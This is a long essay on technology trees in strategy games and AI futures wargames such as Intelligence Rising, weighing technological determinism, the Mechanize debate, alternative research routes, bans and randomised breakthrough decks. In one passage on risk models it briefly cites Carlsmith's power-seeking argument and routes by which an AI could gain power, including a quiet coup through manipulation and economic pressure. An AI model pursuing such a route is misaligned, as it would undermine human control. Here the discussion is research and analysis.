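Playing more games can show how people or language models respond to a technology tree, but not whether real research has to follow its links. A designer who draws a tree may be making three separate claims about real research: that advances come in a fixed order, that they will arrive sooner or later whatever people choose, and that each has set effects on society.

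A technology can depend on earlier ones without being inevitable or having a predetermined use. Nobody can build a telescope without lenses, so lens grinding has to come first, but people who grind lenses may never build a telescope. If they do, they might use it mainly for war, navigation or astronomy.

Technological determinism is the usual name for a combination of these claims. The economist Robert Heilbroner opened *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. As Ghys summarises Heilbroner's view, determinism holds that technology develops in a fixed sequence and that it imposes certain social and political features on society.

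Fixed prerequisites can still allow many orders. A team can complete the six-node example in 22 orders, compared with 720 if the nodes had no links. Two lanes of four levels each allow 70 orders, because a team can switch between lanes. A single research track allows only one. "Technology has a fixed order" can therefore mean that some advances need others, which hardly anyone disputes, or that advances could have come in only one order.

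### Order in four historical games

Ghys found a set sequence in all four games he compared, but the links between technologies had different meanings. In Empire Earth, many links seem to have no causal basis and only stop a player from researching two upgrades with the same effect at once. Civilization IV has more meaningful links, and it sometimes loosens the order with an OR link, such as the one that lets either flight or artillery lead to rocketry.

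Prerequisites that look reasonable individually can combine into strange requirements. Ghys traced one chain in Civilization IV from mysticism through meditation, philosophy, nationalism, constitution, corporation, replaceable parts, industrialism and plastics to robotics. A player can reach nationalism through divine right instead of philosophy, but divine right also requires mysticism, so no civilisation in the game can build robots without first discovering mysticism. Ford, in *eXplore, eXpand, eXploit, eXterminate*, found a similar chain in Civilization V, where particle physics requires chivalry.

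Long chains are risky because one wrong link breaks them. If each of the nine links from mysticism to robotics had an independent 90% chance of describing a real necessity, the chance that all nine did would be only 39%.

Soren Johnson, who designed Civilization IV, gave Ghys an example of a wrong link in its tech tree. Earlier games in the series had required the alphabet before writing, which is backwards, since a society can write without an alphabet. Civilization IV corrected this but still required the alphabet for literature and drama, although China had both without ever developing one. Johnson said that the mistake was clear but that "the tech tree could only be so flexible".

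He defends the tree by arguing that players would otherwise choose at random. Someone who spends several turns researching gunpowder needs to know that they can then make musketeers and gain an advantage in combat by a certain year. That is a good reason for a game to have fixed links, but it doesn't show that any particular link reflects history.

Designers also disagree about order when they can look back at a technology's whole history. Slocombe's *Playing Games with Technology* compares the Computers advance across six Civilization games.

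| Game | What a player needs first | What Computers leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization (1991) | Mathematics, Electronics | Robotics, Space Flight |
| Civilization II (1996) | Mass Production, Miniaturization | Robotics, Space Flight |
| Civilization III (2001) | Entry to the Modern era | Laser, Miniaturization |
| Civilization IV (2005) | Radio (and Plastics in an expansion) | Genetics, Fiber Optics, Robotics |
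| Civilization V (2010) | Electronics, Mass Media | Robotics |
| Civilization VI (2016) | Electricity, Radio | Telecommunications, Robotics |

Miniaturization comes before computers in the 1996 game and after them in the 2001 game. Slocombe connects the changes to how people were using computers at the time. The early games treat computers as machines for calculation and space exploration, and the later ones tie them to communication and mass media. Some of the changes probably had more to do with game balance, so the table does not show six theories of how computing developed. But all six design teams already knew how people had invented computers, while the designer of an AI game has to draw links between things that do not exist yet.

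Giving each society its own tree does not solve the problem. In Age of Empires, every civilisation has the same basic tree with different technologies missing. The Greeks cannot have monotheism, and the Persians cannot have coinage, although the historical Persians were known for using coins on a large scale. Bruce Shelley, one of the designers, admitted to Ghys that coinage "worked better for another" civilisation. The designers of an AI game with separate trees for China and the United States would similarly have to decide what each country can invent.

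Play the Past's *Technoscience in Virtual Worlds* argues that a technology tree is deterministic in form, even if its contents are accurate. Players know from the start that the calendar can be discovered and how many turns it will take. Real inventors know neither, so a tree that puts the calendar next in order also implies that it will be invented.

### Do inventions arrive when they become possible?

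The main evidence that inventions are inevitable is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such inventions. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, but that nobody can know in advance what will be invented. Even if they were right, a designer could not use their conclusions to work out what belongs in a tree of future AI.

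Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of the electric light that lists 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

In a later article, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton gave two conditions for a discovery to become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a good number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. A technology tree represents only the first condition. Attention depends partly on what people want and what governments and companies fund, so people can still affect what gets discovered by deciding what to work on.

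If ten teams are working on the same invention and each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding in any year, there is a 41% chance that at least one other team also succeeds in the year of the first success. With two teams, the chance is about 5%. A simultaneous invention is therefore evidence that many people were trying, as well as evidence that the invention had become possible.

A list of inventions that were made independently more than once also leaves out everything people could have invented but never did. Kelly acknowledges that convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time.

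The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a more careful claim, his technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He conjectures that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify which devices will provide these capabilities, when they will arrive, or in what order. Bostrom can therefore combine it with differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If all these capabilities will eventually arrive, their order may be the most important thing people can still choose.

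### Mechanize's case that AI's future is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that technologies arrive inevitably and in a fixed order. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work in the economy. They write that, as a first approximation, people will invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by similar means, whatever choices they make now. They describe the technology tree as something people discover rather than design.

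Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence for a fixed order. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

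These cases support quick arrival better than they support a fixed order. Hall and Héroult worked from much the same chemistry, so their case does not show what a society with a different science would have invented. Barnett and colleagues therefore compare the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years before they met in 1519. Both had irrigation, cities with street grids, currency, the concept of zero and professional armies. This independence makes the comparison better evidence, but Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities after the fact. A fairer test would list the technologies first, then check how many each society had and in what order they appeared.

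Barnett and colleagues also argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were available instead, but could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They think AI is like the weapons, because a country without it would fall far behind economically. They conclude that companies will inevitably build AI agents that fully replace human workers, and that people can only decide whether to speed this up.

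Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be a counterexample, but argue that it has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or longer to bring a competitive advantage. They also accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, which weakens their claim about order. If a government delays one technology by ten years, any other technology due within those years will arrive first. They could reply that they only said "roughly", but ten years is as long as a whole game of Intelligence Rising, and in a real race it could determine whether safety techniques are ready before the systems that need them.

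Mechanize also has an interest in the conclusion. The essay is partly a recruitment document and ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Someone who thinks AI will replace workers anyway has less reason to turn down a job building it. This does not make the historical evidence wrong, and a company can consistently hire people to hasten something it expects to happen.

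Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He writes that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent but seems to be moving in that direction, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could navigate the tree. If he is right, past failures to control technology are weaker evidence about the future. But his objection depends on coordination improving quickly enough to affect AI, which is hard to predict.

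### Inventions that came late or never came

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* is the longest reply to Mechanize. Its title compares Mechanize's essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago is not neutral either, since he co-founded Workshop Labs and argues for AI that helps people do their jobs. He agrees that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues that societies at a similar level of development can choose what to work on and sometimes ignore an invention within reach.

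Drago's best example against a fixed order is the wheel. Barnett and colleagues list it among the things that different civilisations invented independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica, however, put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and still had no carts. Some historians say this was because there were no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or carts themselves.

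A Greek machine from the second century BC tracked the movements of the heavens, and nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years.

These cases count against the idea that invention quickly follows once its preconditions are in place, though in none of them did a technology appear before its prerequisites. A determinist can answer that carts, complex machines and durable concrete all eventually arrived. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can count as one that is still on its way. He adds that spreading an invention is different from inventing it. Wheeled transport reached Mexico from Europe, so we cannot know whether the Aztecs would eventually have made carts themselves.

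The idea that every technology arrives eventually is not much use in a game about AI. Intelligence Rising covers eight to twelve years, so an advance that arrives five centuries late might as well be impossible, and a team that plans to build on it will lose.

Drago also argues that people have steered technology on purpose. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. He thinks AI is a product of similar choices, such as the donations that started OpenAI when nobody expected a return, and Google's decision to publish its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These examples show that money and policy can change when an advance happens. If they shift some advances more than others, they can also change the order.

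### How finely to divide a technology

Another criticism comes from the social construction of technology, a theory of how social groups influence the design of machines. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* explains it through Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1987 study of the bicycle. In the nineteenth century, most people agreed that the penny-farthing had problems but disagreed about what they were, and inventors produced many different designs. Some riders opposed air-filled tyres because they needed maintenance and slipped in mud, and others found them ugly.

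According to Pinch and Bijker, the modern bicycle became the standard design because enough groups came to accept it and stopped seeing its remaining problems as faults. Its air-filled tyres, for example, still need pumping and patching.

Whether this contradicts Mechanize depends on how finely we divide a technology. If the node is "a two-wheeled vehicle powered by its rider", the bicycle looks hard to avoid, since so many people were trying to build one. If the node is "a chain-driven bicycle with air-filled tyres", it looks much more like the outcome of an argument. The same history looks more inevitable, and less like a matter of choice, when the nodes are broader.

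The same question arises at the top of the Intelligence Rising tree, where a single goal-pursuing system (AGI) and a collection of limited services (CAIS) are separate forms of RTAI. A designer who thought the difference unimportant could combine them in a single node called "very advanced AI". Players would then have no reason to argue about which kind to build, although the safety of the outcome might depend on it. Barnett and colleagues would probably say competition will settle the matter, since they consider autonomous agents versus tools that assist people a false choice.

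### Are the social effects set as well?

Some of the trees that Ghys studied also include social change. In Civilization IV, bronze working makes slavery available, and democracy requires the printing press. Environmentalism requires either plastics or nuclear fission. Johnson explained that plastics led to a boom in disposable goods, which eventually made people notice how much they were wasting. Other links run from social change to technology. Paper requires either civil service or theology, which suggests that bureaucrats or priests created the demand for it.

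History gives some support to the idea that technology limits what kind of society can exist. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, gives the example of rice, which needs irrigation that somebody has to organise and pay for. But the same technology can have very different results in different societies. Printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass were all invented in China, but China developed them in different directions from Renaissance Europe. Slocombe cites the historian George Basalla, who attributes this to differences in cultural values. A technology tree that gave the printing press the same effect in every society would leave out these differences.

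Even if AI were certain to arrive, its effects might not be fixed. *Human agency at stake*, another contribution to the Mechanize debate, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that this is not what limits human agency. A government that could not prevent automation might still decide who owns the machines, how to tax them and what happens to people who lose their jobs.

In Intelligence Rising, players can take policy actions that reduce the harm an application causes. But the designers decided the kinds of harm in advance, and Automated Propaganda gives the same soft power to whichever team develops it.

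### Using a tree without believing in it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a predefined technology tree for four years and then concluded that "There is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow". They explain that technology both affects and responds to geopolitics, the economy and the actions of states.

The conclusion fits the parts of the game that players can influence, namely who reaches RTAI, when, and how safely. In some games they paused before anyone built AGI or CAIS, which often prevented a catastrophe. But no player could change the order of research within a lane, so the games provide no evidence about whether that order is fixed. The facilitators' view of it must come from somewhere else.

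A designer can use a technology tree without believing that technology has a fixed order. Johnson knew that his alphabet rule was wrong about China but kept it because the game needed clear links. Whether such errors matter depends on what people want to learn from the game. For example, officials practising how to respond when a rival is close to completing a dangerous system need a believable system and some warning, and almost any reasonable order of advances will provide both.

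Suppose officials use a game to decide whether to fund cyberdefence ahead of cyberweapons. Drago sees no reason in principle why offensive tools must come first. But if the designer has made automated attacks a prerequisite for automated defence, the policy cannot work in the game, however well the officials play. They might believe they had tested the policy, even though the technology tree had ruled it out from the start.

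Players can also learn a tree's assumptions without noticing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that playing gave people a more nuanced understanding of AI progress and made them more willing to accept that transformative AI was possible, partly because the game gave them a concrete path to it. These are facilitators' impressions, but if playing with a tree can convince people that transformative AI is possible, it can probably also convince them that it will arrive in a particular way. Some of the players worked at AI companies or were preparing for careers in AI governance. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe that technology drives history, the belief has real consequences even if it is false.

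A strategy game can fix the order of technologies without making their arrival depend mainly on how much a player spends. Crusader Kings II, which is set in medieval Europe, has eighteen technologies that each advance along a single track. New ideas start in particular provinces and spread slowly to their neighbours, and players influence them mostly by sending members of their court to help. The game's lead designer told Play the Past that medieval rulers hardly ever paid for research.

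In Civilization: Beyond Earth (2014), a technology's effects can depend on a society's outlook. According to Play the Past's *Beyond Trees*, societies develop this outlook through their research and their responses to events. A player who researches Alien Evolution gains no technological benefit from it unless their society has adopted Harmony, an outlook that favours living with alien life.

An AI game could borrow from both. A large training run might need a government's permission for a data centre as well as a successful roll, and Automated Propaganda might add less soft power in a country that had passed a law against it. To check the order itself, the facilitator could ask players after each session which links they doubted, as Avin and colleagues asked about their rulings in the freeform games. If AI researchers from several groups rejected the same link, the designer would have a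 good reason to remove it or add an alternative path.

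## Several routes to the same ability

Designers use OR links to give players alternative paths. In Civilization IV, either flight or artillery leads to rocketry, so a player who neglects aircraft can still build missiles. The route still affects the rest of the game, since a player who comes through artillery has stronger guns by then but no air force.

Civilization IV also has mixed links, which Ghys calls "and/or ports". A technology with a mixed link has one fixed requirement and a choice of technologies for the second. In an AI game, for example, an automated researcher might always need a language model, plus either a software agent or a world simulator.

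Routes can also share an earlier step, which is easier to miss. In Civilization IV, for example, both routes to nationalism go through mysticism. Counting the arrows into a node can therefore overstate the number of separate routes, so a designer has to trace each route back to its start to see which steps they share.

At the top of the Intelligence Rising tree, a team can win by safely building either AGI or CAIS. This differs from an OR link, such as flight or artillery leading to rocketry, because AGI and CAIS are different technologies, and only AGI is a goal-pursuing system. If governments signed a treaty against goal-pursuing systems and a company built CAIS instead, the treaty would have done what its supporters wanted. If they banned artillery research to stop missiles and a rival built missiles through flight, the ban would have failed.

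A team's chances would also depend heavily on whether RTAI needed the top of one lane or of both. Suppose each lane has four levels, and a team can work on both lanes at once with a 70% chance per turn of completing the next level in each. It has a 78% chance of finishing within five turns if either lane is enough, and a 28% chance if it needs both.

### What a second route adds

The three-step chain, with a one-in-two chance of completing each step per turn, has a 50% chance of being complete within five turns. Suppose there are two routes to an automated researcher, coding agents and simulators, and each is a chain of this kind. If work on both goes ahead at full effort and luck on one does not affect the other, the chance that both fail within five turns is 50% × 50%, or 25%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%.

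If both routes start with the same step, such as training a large language model, the chance is about 69%. Half the time the language model arrives in the first turn, which leaves four turns and a 90% chance of completing the other two steps on at least one route. A quarter of the time it arrives in the second turn, which leaves three turns and a 75% chance. An eighth of the time it arrives in the third, which leaves two turns and a 44% chance. If it arrives later, there isn't enough time for the other two steps. Weighting these chances gives 45% + 19% + 5%. The result is the same if the shared step comes last.

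| Turns played | One route | Two routes that share a step | Two separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 22% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 48% | 53% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| 6 | 66% | 83% | 88% |
| 8 | 86% | 95% | 98% |

A single laboratory with limited staff may gain nothing from the second route. If splitting its staff cut the chance per step to one in four on each route, it would have about a 20% chance of finishing at least one route within five turns, compared with 50% if it put everyone on one. The second route matters mainly because different laboratories can take different routes.

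Two laboratories working separately on the same route also have a 75% chance that at least one finishes within five turns. Taking different routes helps when a route might be a dead end. If each route had a one-in-two chance of being impossible, the chance would be 38% for two laboratories on the same route and 44% for two on different routes. Laboratories on different routes would also be harder to stop.

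### Bans and choke points

Suppose governments ban one step on the coding-agent route before play begins, and everybody obeys. In a tree with only that route, the chance of an automated researcher within five turns falls from 50% to 0%. In a tree that also has the simulator route, the chance falls from 75% to 50%, and the average wait rises from 4.7 turns to 6. At two years per turn, the ban delays the researcher in that second tree by about two and a half years.

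A player who has seen only the single-route tree learns that a ban works completely, because each of the three steps is a choke point that everybody has to pass through. Governments can ban whichever step is easiest to inspect and ignore the rest. In the tree with two separate routes, none of the six steps is a choke point, so a player learns that a ban only delays the ability and has to decide how to use the delay.

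A step that both routes share is again a choke point. If both start with a large language model, banning the training of such models brings the figure back to 0%, while banning a later step on only one route leaves it at 50%. An official deciding where to apply a ban therefore needs to know which steps the routes share, and a tree with only one route can't show this.

An input that every route uses can also be a target, even if it is not a node. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI progress in their games but did not stop it, and made the world less stable. A chip shortage lowers the odds of every project without closing any route. If it halved the chance of completing each step, the chance of finishing at least one of two separate routes within five turns would fall from 75% to 20%, a larger drop than banning one route outright would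 cause. However, the facilitators decided how much a shortage hurt, so the finding depends on their view of how much AI research needs new chips.

A government that has banned a line of research at home can also get the result by stealing it from a country that has not, and theft was common in the games. The technology tree has no arrow for theft, so players who use the tree to plan a ban may overlook this route.

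*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how a projected timeline changes under different diplomatic choices. A tree with several routes to an ability suits such questions, because a group can close one route and see how much later the ability tends to arrive. If the tree has only one route, closing it means the ability never arrives.

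### Olympiad mathematics and grid puzzles

In one well-documented case, AI developers reached nearly the same mathematical ability by two routes. The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 points out of 42, which was silver-medal standard and one point short of gold.

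The two systems worked in formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof used Lean. People first had to translate the problems into these languages. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, enough for a gold medal. Both used general language models that read the problems in English and wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI used former medallists to grade its answers.

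A technology tree drawn in late 2024 with formal proof search as the only prerequisite for gold-medal mathematics would have been wrong within a year. The link would have looked well supported at the time, since formal systems had just come within a point of gold. Players would have come away believing that they could keep a rival from gold by blocking its work on formal proof.

Harmonic, an American company, announced in the same month that its system had also reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by the formal route, with proofs in Lean. By 2026 the approaches had partly merged. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI generated in a single batch, many of them formalized in Lean.

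The two routes probably shared a first step, since AlphaProof combined a language model with reinforcement learning and the general models of 2025 also relied on both. A ban on large language models would have blocked both routes. The case is also hard to place in Intelligence Rising, which has one lane for language and another for reinforcement learning.

The results differ slightly as well. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but a person has to check one written in prose. That hardly matters in a contest with expert markers, but it matters more to an engineer who wants a guarantee that a program has no faults. A designer with that use in mind might draw two nodes instead of one.

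ARC-AGI-2 is a second case. It tests whether a system can work out the rule behind a puzzle made of coloured grids from a few examples. In early February 2026 the developer Johan Land reached about 73% with a search program that used existing models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to generate many candidate answers and choose among them. Within days, Google's new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85%. The two methods partly overlap, because Deep Think also explores several lines of reasoning before it answers.

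Land's search depended on the models inside it, so these routes had even more in common than the olympiad ones. But a ban on training new models would not have stopped him, since the models he needed already existed. In a game, a team that cannot afford a large training run might likewise gain a level by searching with a model somebody else has released. A tree with only one route to each level leaves out this cheaper option.

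### Models that draw the routes

Some researchers have drawn the routes explicitly. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, based on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Part of the map covers paths to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all the economically useful information work that people do. *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains this part and lists Ross Gruetzemacher, a designer of Intelligence Rising, among the project's collaborators.

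The map has six named approaches:

- simulated evolution;
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements;
- a hybrid of deep learning and older methods that use explicit symbols and rules;
- systems based on what psychologists know about human thought;
- emulation of a whole brain on a computer;
- neuromorphic AI, which borrows low-level processes from the brain without copying its overall structure.

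A seventh entry covers any other method. In general, an approach succeeds once it has both the hardware and the software it needs (an AND link), and high-level machine intelligence arrives as soon as any approach succeeds (an OR link).

The project separates the route to high-level machine intelligence from the kind of machine that results. A collection of systems counts as high-level machine intelligence if it can do the work together, so something like CAIS and something like AGI would both qualify. A later part of the map covers whether the result is one system or many. Intelligence Rising combines the route and the kind of machine in a single choice at the top of the tree.

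The routes on the map all draw on the same forecast of available computing power, and neuromorphic AI may need some of the same neuroscience as brain emulation. But the routes face different obstacles. Many people find brain emulation disturbing or unethical, so the map includes legal and social barriers on that route. Sarma and colleagues also treat emulation as having different bottlenecks from deep learning.

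The MTAIR researchers noticed that OR links can make forecasts too early. Suppose the true date for all six approaches is 2040, and a forecaster's guesses are each independently as likely to be five years early as five years late. The earliest of the six guesses will be 2035 about 98% of the time. AND links produce the opposite error, because the later of two guesses tends to be too late. The researchers did not know which error was larger in their model.

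Game designers face the same problem if they guess the difficulty of each route separately. Players will look for the route that seems easiest, and it may seem so only because the designers underestimated its difficulty.

Later work in the project moved away from research routes. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, published in 2023, presents an interactive model in which readers enter their own probabilities. It uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that advanced AI might seek power and cause a catastrophe. Each of the argument's six propositions assumes the earlier ones, so it is closer to a single chain than to a set of routes.

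Participants in a workshop on that model described several routes through one of its steps: an AI that gains power by legitimate means, a failure of widespread automation, a sudden leap in ability, and a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. The model's intermediate stage, a trillion dollars' worth of damage, fitted some of these much better than others. A designer who draws one arrow between two nodes can likewise hide several possibilities.

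Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to convert written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. The program extracts the structure of an argument, then adds the probabilities. Meyer reports that this takes minutes instead of weeks, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. A game designer might use a similar program to collect the routes that different researchers have written about, though it could not find any others. None of this later work appears to have updated the map of research routes.

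Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they describe as AI more capable than large organisations of people. The pathways are larger scale, new methods, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves AI. Forecasters have past data to extrapolate only for scale.

Genewein and colleagues stress that the four pathways may happen in parallel. The pathways would also help one another. The paper estimates that effective computing power, which takes account of better algorithms as well as more and better hardware, grows about tenfold a year. That growth would allow larger training runs, more agents and more automated research, which could then increase effective computing power further. An ordinary OR link doesn't represent this help, since a player who already has artillery gets no closer to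 rocketry by adding flight. The discounts on related cards in Tresham's board game come closer to representing it.

### Why most trees have few routes

Drawing more routes takes a lot of work. Two lanes of four levels need only six links, but a tree with 40 nodes has 780 pairs that a designer could link, and spending one minute on each would take 13 hours. Checking which two nodes could together open a third would add 9,880 combinations, even if the order of the nodes is already fixed. With about 80 technologies, as in Civilization IV, there are 3,160 pairs.

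Extra routes also add to the research options that had already overwhelmed some players of Intelligence Rising. If one route clearly takes fewer resources than the others, the designer's work on the rest is wasted.

Some routes are missing because nobody knows about them. To allow for this in their seventh entry, the MTAIR researchers counted roughly six approaches in the 65 years since AI research began in 1956, which suggests about a 9% chance of a new one each year. Over the ten years that a game of Intelligence Rising might cover, that would give a 61% chance of at least one new approach. They also suggested that a new approach might take about 20 years to develop, in which case it would rarely be finished within a game. These estimates are rough, and dividing the approaches differently would change the count.

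To allow for unknown routes, a designer could have the facilitator roll each turn for a 5% chance that somebody reaches the final ability by a method not on the tree. Over five turns this gives a 23% chance, even if players have banned every route on the tree. The designer would have little evidence for 5%, but leaving the roll out amounts to choosing 0%, which is also a guess.

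## Breakthrough cards and hidden or shuffled trees

A roll for unlisted methods can add something to the tree, but commercial designers more often use chance to decide which listed advances a player can research. In Intelligence Rising, teams choose their projects, and the dice affect when they complete them. If chance also affects which projects are available, a team cannot count on any particular advance, and planning several steps ahead becomes much harder.

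### Drawing advances from a deck

Stellaris (2016), a game about space empires, has no visible technology tree. Paradox's *Stellaris Dev Diary #11*, written before the game's release, compares research to drawing from a deck of cards. Each empire researches physics, society and engineering at the same time, with a scientist in charge of each. To start a new project in one of these subjects, the player picks one of three possible advances and returns the other two to the deck.

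Some cards are much more likely to appear than others, depending on the technologies an empire already has, its ethics and the scientist's traits. Basic advances are very likely to come up early, so that all players get a fair start. The designer calls the result "a fuzzy, hidden tech tree". PCGamesN's *Stellaris tech tree*, a guide for players, describes the same biased draw in the finished game.

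These weights can work like loose prerequisites. Suppose an AI game has 20 equally likely cards, one of them an automated researcher. That card has a 5% chance of coming up on the first draw. If owning a language model triples its weight, the chance rises to 3 in 22, or about 14%. A team without a language model could still draw the card, which would be impossible in a strict tree. If the card had no weight until the team owned a language model, the language model would be an ordinary prerequisite.

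Stellaris also marks some cards as rare, because a player who skips one may never see it again. A few cards are not in the deck and appear only in special circumstances, such as when scientists investigate debris.

### One decisive card

In the simplest deck, draws are unweighted and players don't choose which card they get. Suppose a group playing an AI game draws one card per turn from a deck of 20 without putting it back, and one card, the automated researcher, is decisive. That card is equally likely to be anywhere in the deck, so the group has a 25% chance of drawing it by turn five and is certain to draw it by turn 20.

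The chance of drawing the decisive card rises each turn that it doesn't appear, from 5% on the first turn to 10% on the eleventh. With dice, a team's chance of success is the same after ten failures as it was at the start.

A designer could also leave players unsure whether the breakthrough is possible. Suppose the designer secretly tosses a coin before the game to decide whether the deck gets the decisive card or an ordinary card in its place. In four typical games, two groups would have the card in their decks, and one of them would have found it after ten draws. Of the three groups still waiting, only one would have the card in its deck. Ten failed draws therefore lower the chance that the card is there from one in two to one in three.

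The chance of success on the next draw has still risen slightly, from 1 in 40 at the start to 1 in 30, because only ten cards remain. A team can become less confident that a breakthrough is possible while each further attempt becomes more likely to produce it, and this continues until the last card.

The table compares these decks with two others. In one, the group shuffles each card back in after drawing it. In the other, players see three cards and keep one, as in Stellaris but with every card equally likely to appear, and they take the decisive card as soon as they see it.

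| Turns played | Card certainly in the deck | Each card shuffled back in | Even chance that the card is in the deck | Choice of three cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 13% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 25% | 89% |
| 15 | 75% | 54% | 38% | 99% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% | 50% | 100% |

Choosing from three cards more than doubles the chance of having the decisive card by turn five. It also lets a team that thinks the automated researcher is too dangerous keep picking something else until turn 20, when no other card remains. With a single draw, players cannot refuse a card, so the game needs a discard rule to represent a laboratory that decides against a dangerous line of research.

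A deck of 20 would be too large for a game as short as Intelligence Rising, which usually lasts four to six turns. With one draw per turn, the decisive card would appear in only 20% to 30% of games. In 43 five-turn games, about 11 groups would see it. Most groups would miss the rapid progress that the designers most wanted them to experience.

If four teams each drew a card per turn from a shared 20-card deck, they would go through it in five turns. A designer could also place the decisive card at random in one of the third to sixth positions, so that with one draw per turn it would always arrive on one of turns three to six.

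When breakthroughs come from a shuffled deck, research spending helps a team only if it gives extra draws. If each unit of talent gave a team one draw from a shared deck, a team with six of the ten units in play would find the decisive card in 60% of games, and a team with one unit would still find it in 10%.

### Card games about AI

No AI futures exercise appears to have published rules for a breakthrough deck. The closest examples are hobby games. The Game Crafter's *Manipulate Generations of Technological Advancement in this Time Traveling Card Game* describes a game for two to four players in which corporations send mercenaries through time to alter the history of technology and bring the singularity closer. Board Game Matcher's *Conquest of A.I* describes a game with 54 technology cards in which players must collect six innovations to build an AI by 2023.

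A deck can also keep a rough historical order. Board Game Directory's *Apotheosis of Technology* describes a 2011 card game about the next thousand years of technology, with a small deck for each century. Players start with two cards from the twenty-first-century deck. In the 20-card example, a designer could make four stacks of five and put the automated researcher in the last one. Players could then draw that card no earlier than turn 16, and would have a 60% chance of having it by turn 18.

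*The AI Safety Game*, which Donald Hobson created and other players later revived, uses cards to set a random problem, and players do no research during the game. According to *The AI Safety Game (UPDATED)*, players draw one card from each of six decks, including Compute, Politics and Problem. They then invent a plan to save the world with what is on the cards, and the group argues about whether it would work.

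Intelligence Rising also has cards, but teams choose them from a menu instead of drawing them. Chance also has a role outside research, since CSER mentions that the designers wrote rules for generating random events.

### When the facilitator introduces the advance

The facilitator of Intelligence Rising can change the effect of an agreement by announcing a discovery from outside the game. In one online game, the American and Chinese teams agreed to police research into more capable AI at Alphabet and Tencent, and expected progress to stop. At the end of the turn, the facilitator told them that companies nobody was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue. Alphabet and Tencent then used their influence to persuade other companies to stop, but some carried on.

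*AGI development role playing game* describes a simpler game, based on Intelligence Rising, that relies even more on facilitators. It has 8 to 20 players and five rounds, each representing three years. At the start of each round, the facilitators present five to eight scenarios that follow from the players' earlier actions. They have to prepare 25 to 40 scenarios over the whole game, as well as a final set of outcomes.

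This method lets the facilitator respond to the players, which a shuffled deck cannot do. If two governments have just signed a treaty, the facilitator can introduce an outside discovery to test whether the treaty survives. But the timing depends on what the facilitator thinks the group should experience. If outside companies always make a discovery soon after a treaty, players may conclude that treaties on AI research fail, when the facilitator only wanted to make the session more interesting.

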